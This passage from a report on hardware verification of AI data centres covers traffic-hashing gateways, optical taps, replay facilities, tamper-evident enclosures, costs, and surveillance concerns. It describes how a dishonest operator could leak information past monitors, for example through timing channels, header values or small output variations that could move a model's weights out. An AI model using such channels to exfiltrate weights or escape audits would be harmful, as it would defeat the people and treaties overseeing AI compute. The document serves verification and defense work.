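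In their design, each side supplies some of the parts and checks the other's with optical splitters. A splitter is a passive component that sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre, and it has no processor or software to tamper with. The operator puts one on the fibre that carries hashes to the auditor, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the auditor receives nothing else. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the operator from using this connection to interfere with the auditor's copy.

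The auditor's hashing device could also signal by sending hashes slightly early or late, so the operator supplies a device that puts them back on a regular schedule. The auditor uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered the hashes.

The random values for the packet headers come from the same coin-flip procedure that the auditor and operator can use to choose a sample. If one side picked the values alone, it could use them to send messages. The two sides prepare the values in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for a coin flip, and they use them strictly in order. Each side can watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the gateway used the right values.

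An auditor can guess very short texts from their hashes as easily as it can guess customers' names. Models typically have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the auditor could read a conversation if each token were hashed separately in a predictable wrapper. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

### Cost, scale and the remaining leak

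Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Their deliberately pessimistic storage estimate for a full-sized data centre assumes 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte message. A year of this traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard disks, which they estimate at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

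The example fleet produces much less text. If its 37 million daily replies average 300 tokens, storing them in the same wasteful format would take about 800 terabytes a year. That would fit on 29 disks of the size they assume, which would cost about €14,500.

So far the design exists only on paper and in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The example fleet would send about 200 megabits a second on average, and the full-sized data centre about 320,000. Specialized hardware should be able to close that gap. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial taps to monitor trading. Nobody has yet put the parts together, and Cankaya and colleagues say security specialists should try to defeat the system before anyone relies on it.

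The largest remaining leak comes from variation in the model's outputs. Replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token within that tolerance. For 200,000 GPUs at full load, this comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per token, the example fleet would need about 20 years to send out that model, but it could still send out a short result quickly. Deterministic software would reduce the amount an operator could hide towards zero.

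All of this assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, so someone still has to look for radio transmitters, extra cables and other hidden connections.

### A separate facility for replay

The replay facility needs the operator's model and its users' conversations, so neither the operator nor the auditor can hand control of the facility to the other. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control. The auditor supplies, secures and runs the computers, while the operator controls the space around them and everything that leaves it. The operator can block radio signals with metal shielding, supervise the auditor's staff, check what their screens show, and make sure nobody carries out a storage device. Only an agreed amount of information may leave, such as a pass or fail for each record.

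Choosing computers for the replay is harder, because an exact replay works best on the same type of chip the operator used, and that type might contain a hidden flaw that makes false results look right. Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling such chips with taps like those in the gateway, or imitating them in software on trusted hardware. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that full imitation has an overhead of around 10,000 times and is practical only at a very small scale. A less demanding check is to convert the program to run on the auditor's own hardware and see whether the results roughly agree.

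### Sealed enclosures

Receipts and location checks are only as reliable as the enclosure around the chip, because an operator who can open it unnoticed may be able to steal the keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of interference that an inspector can find later, while a tamper-responsive one immediately erases the keys or permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, which is what most audits need. Tamper response is for guarantees about future use, since an operator might otherwise break the seal openly and keep using the chip.

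One way to detect tampering is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties. According to Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, a circuit with a backup battery usually monitors the mesh continuously. A battery-free alternative is to derive a secret key from the mesh's physical properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. But reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

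Researchers have also tried filling the case with radio waves, because a tool pushed inside changes how the waves travel. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the case to learn how the sensor reacts. The reconfigurable surface in the title can change how it reflects radio waves, which should make the signals harder to predict.

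Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a sealed case has to let cooling air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in.

Repairs are another problem because they can involve breaking an enclosure's seal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on a large training run at Meta. At that rate, the example fleet would have four or five failures a day with every chip running. Some would not require opening a machine, but the auditor could still see seals broken regularly. The operator could put spare chips inside each enclosure and leave it shut until several chips had failed.

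One stolen attestation key may be enough to unlock the weights, so the auditor would have to check the seals on all 1,200 machines, not just a sample. But each round of checks covers every replica that has run since the previous round, however briefly, as long as the seals are hard to replace.

### What exists in late 2026

| Design | State of development | What an auditor could use in the meantime |
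|---|---|---|
| Receipts from a guarantee processor | Published designs and a prototype that measures power | Attestation reports from existing processors |
| Remote checks of chip location | Studies, a small exercise and a patent | Inspections and cameras |
| Gateway that fingerprints all traffic | Published design and a simulation | Commercial taps that record and timestamp traffic |
| Tamper-proof enclosures for AI servers | In development | Seals, cameras and inspections |

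Lucid Computing appears closest to offering a usable service. Its *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how to download a file with a processor's signed report, its certificates and the software measurements, and how to check it with the chip maker. The service uses attestation from existing processors, so it shares that attestation's weaknesses against an operator who can open the machine.

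In a recruitment post by jonathan h, TamperSec claims that its product, a physical enclosure, stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling safeguards built into the chip. The post also advertises for an engineer to design and prototype hardware, so the enclosure was probably unfinished at the time.

Amodo Design appears to have contributed research. A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* links to the company's June 2026 note on verification algorithms and describes it as recent work on checking both training and inference. Turning a published algorithm into a device that an operator could install would still take substantial work.

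The best sealed hardware on the market protects much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

The field is also small. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people took part in a first workshop on verifying AI treaties. The broader *AViD Workshop 2026* drew over 100 researchers and engineers in May.

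### Surveillance and trade secrets

Under a proposal called Plan A, the United States and China would track AI chips, and chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Some critics called it a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects that description and compares the plan to US rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies but have not made society much less free. Phones and laptops would need no licence, since they don't contain chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000.

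The comparison works fairly well for registering chips and checking where they are. It works less well for the gateway, which requires the operator to keep everything that users write and read for as long as an auditor might ask for it. The auditor receives only hashes, but a thief could still steal the stored text, or a court could order the operator to hand it over. Keeping the text for less time would reduce this risk but limit how far back the auditor could check.

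Critics also worry about control, because Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse", and suggest requiring several states to approve any rule change. They also describe a version that can verify but not block, which would be enough for an audit. They concede that early versions would probably need inspections and a register of chip owners and locations, although the original idea was that authorities would know neither where the chips were nor what they were doing.

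Operators also have reason to object, because monitoring devices could expose their models and code. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that hardware could verify complex claims without revealing sensitive information. For example, a guarantee processor might release only a signed "yes". This works if a program can decide whether the operator followed the rule. For cases where a person has to judge, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the auditor's representative read the records in a supervised room and take nothing away.

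The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks such confidential checks are possible today at a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, but that extremely sensitive ones would need serious investment in data centre security. Computations that involve a company's most advanced model are probably closer to the extremely sensitive kind.

### Untrusted suppliers and existing chips

A monitoring device is also a good place to hide a spying tool. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, physically scanning the finished devices, and completely taking apart a random sample. The operator could also cut the devices off from the internet and limit what they send. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two produce. One dishonest manufacturer then couldn't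 falsify a receipt alone, though each extra supplier might create another opportunity for sabotage.

Most existing chips were not designed to provide evidence for verification. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

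Adding devices to existing machines would be faster. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. But an attacker can separate an added device from its chip more easily than a built-in one, so an added device depends more on the enclosure. The gateway requires no changes to the chips, and the example fleet might need only one gateway.
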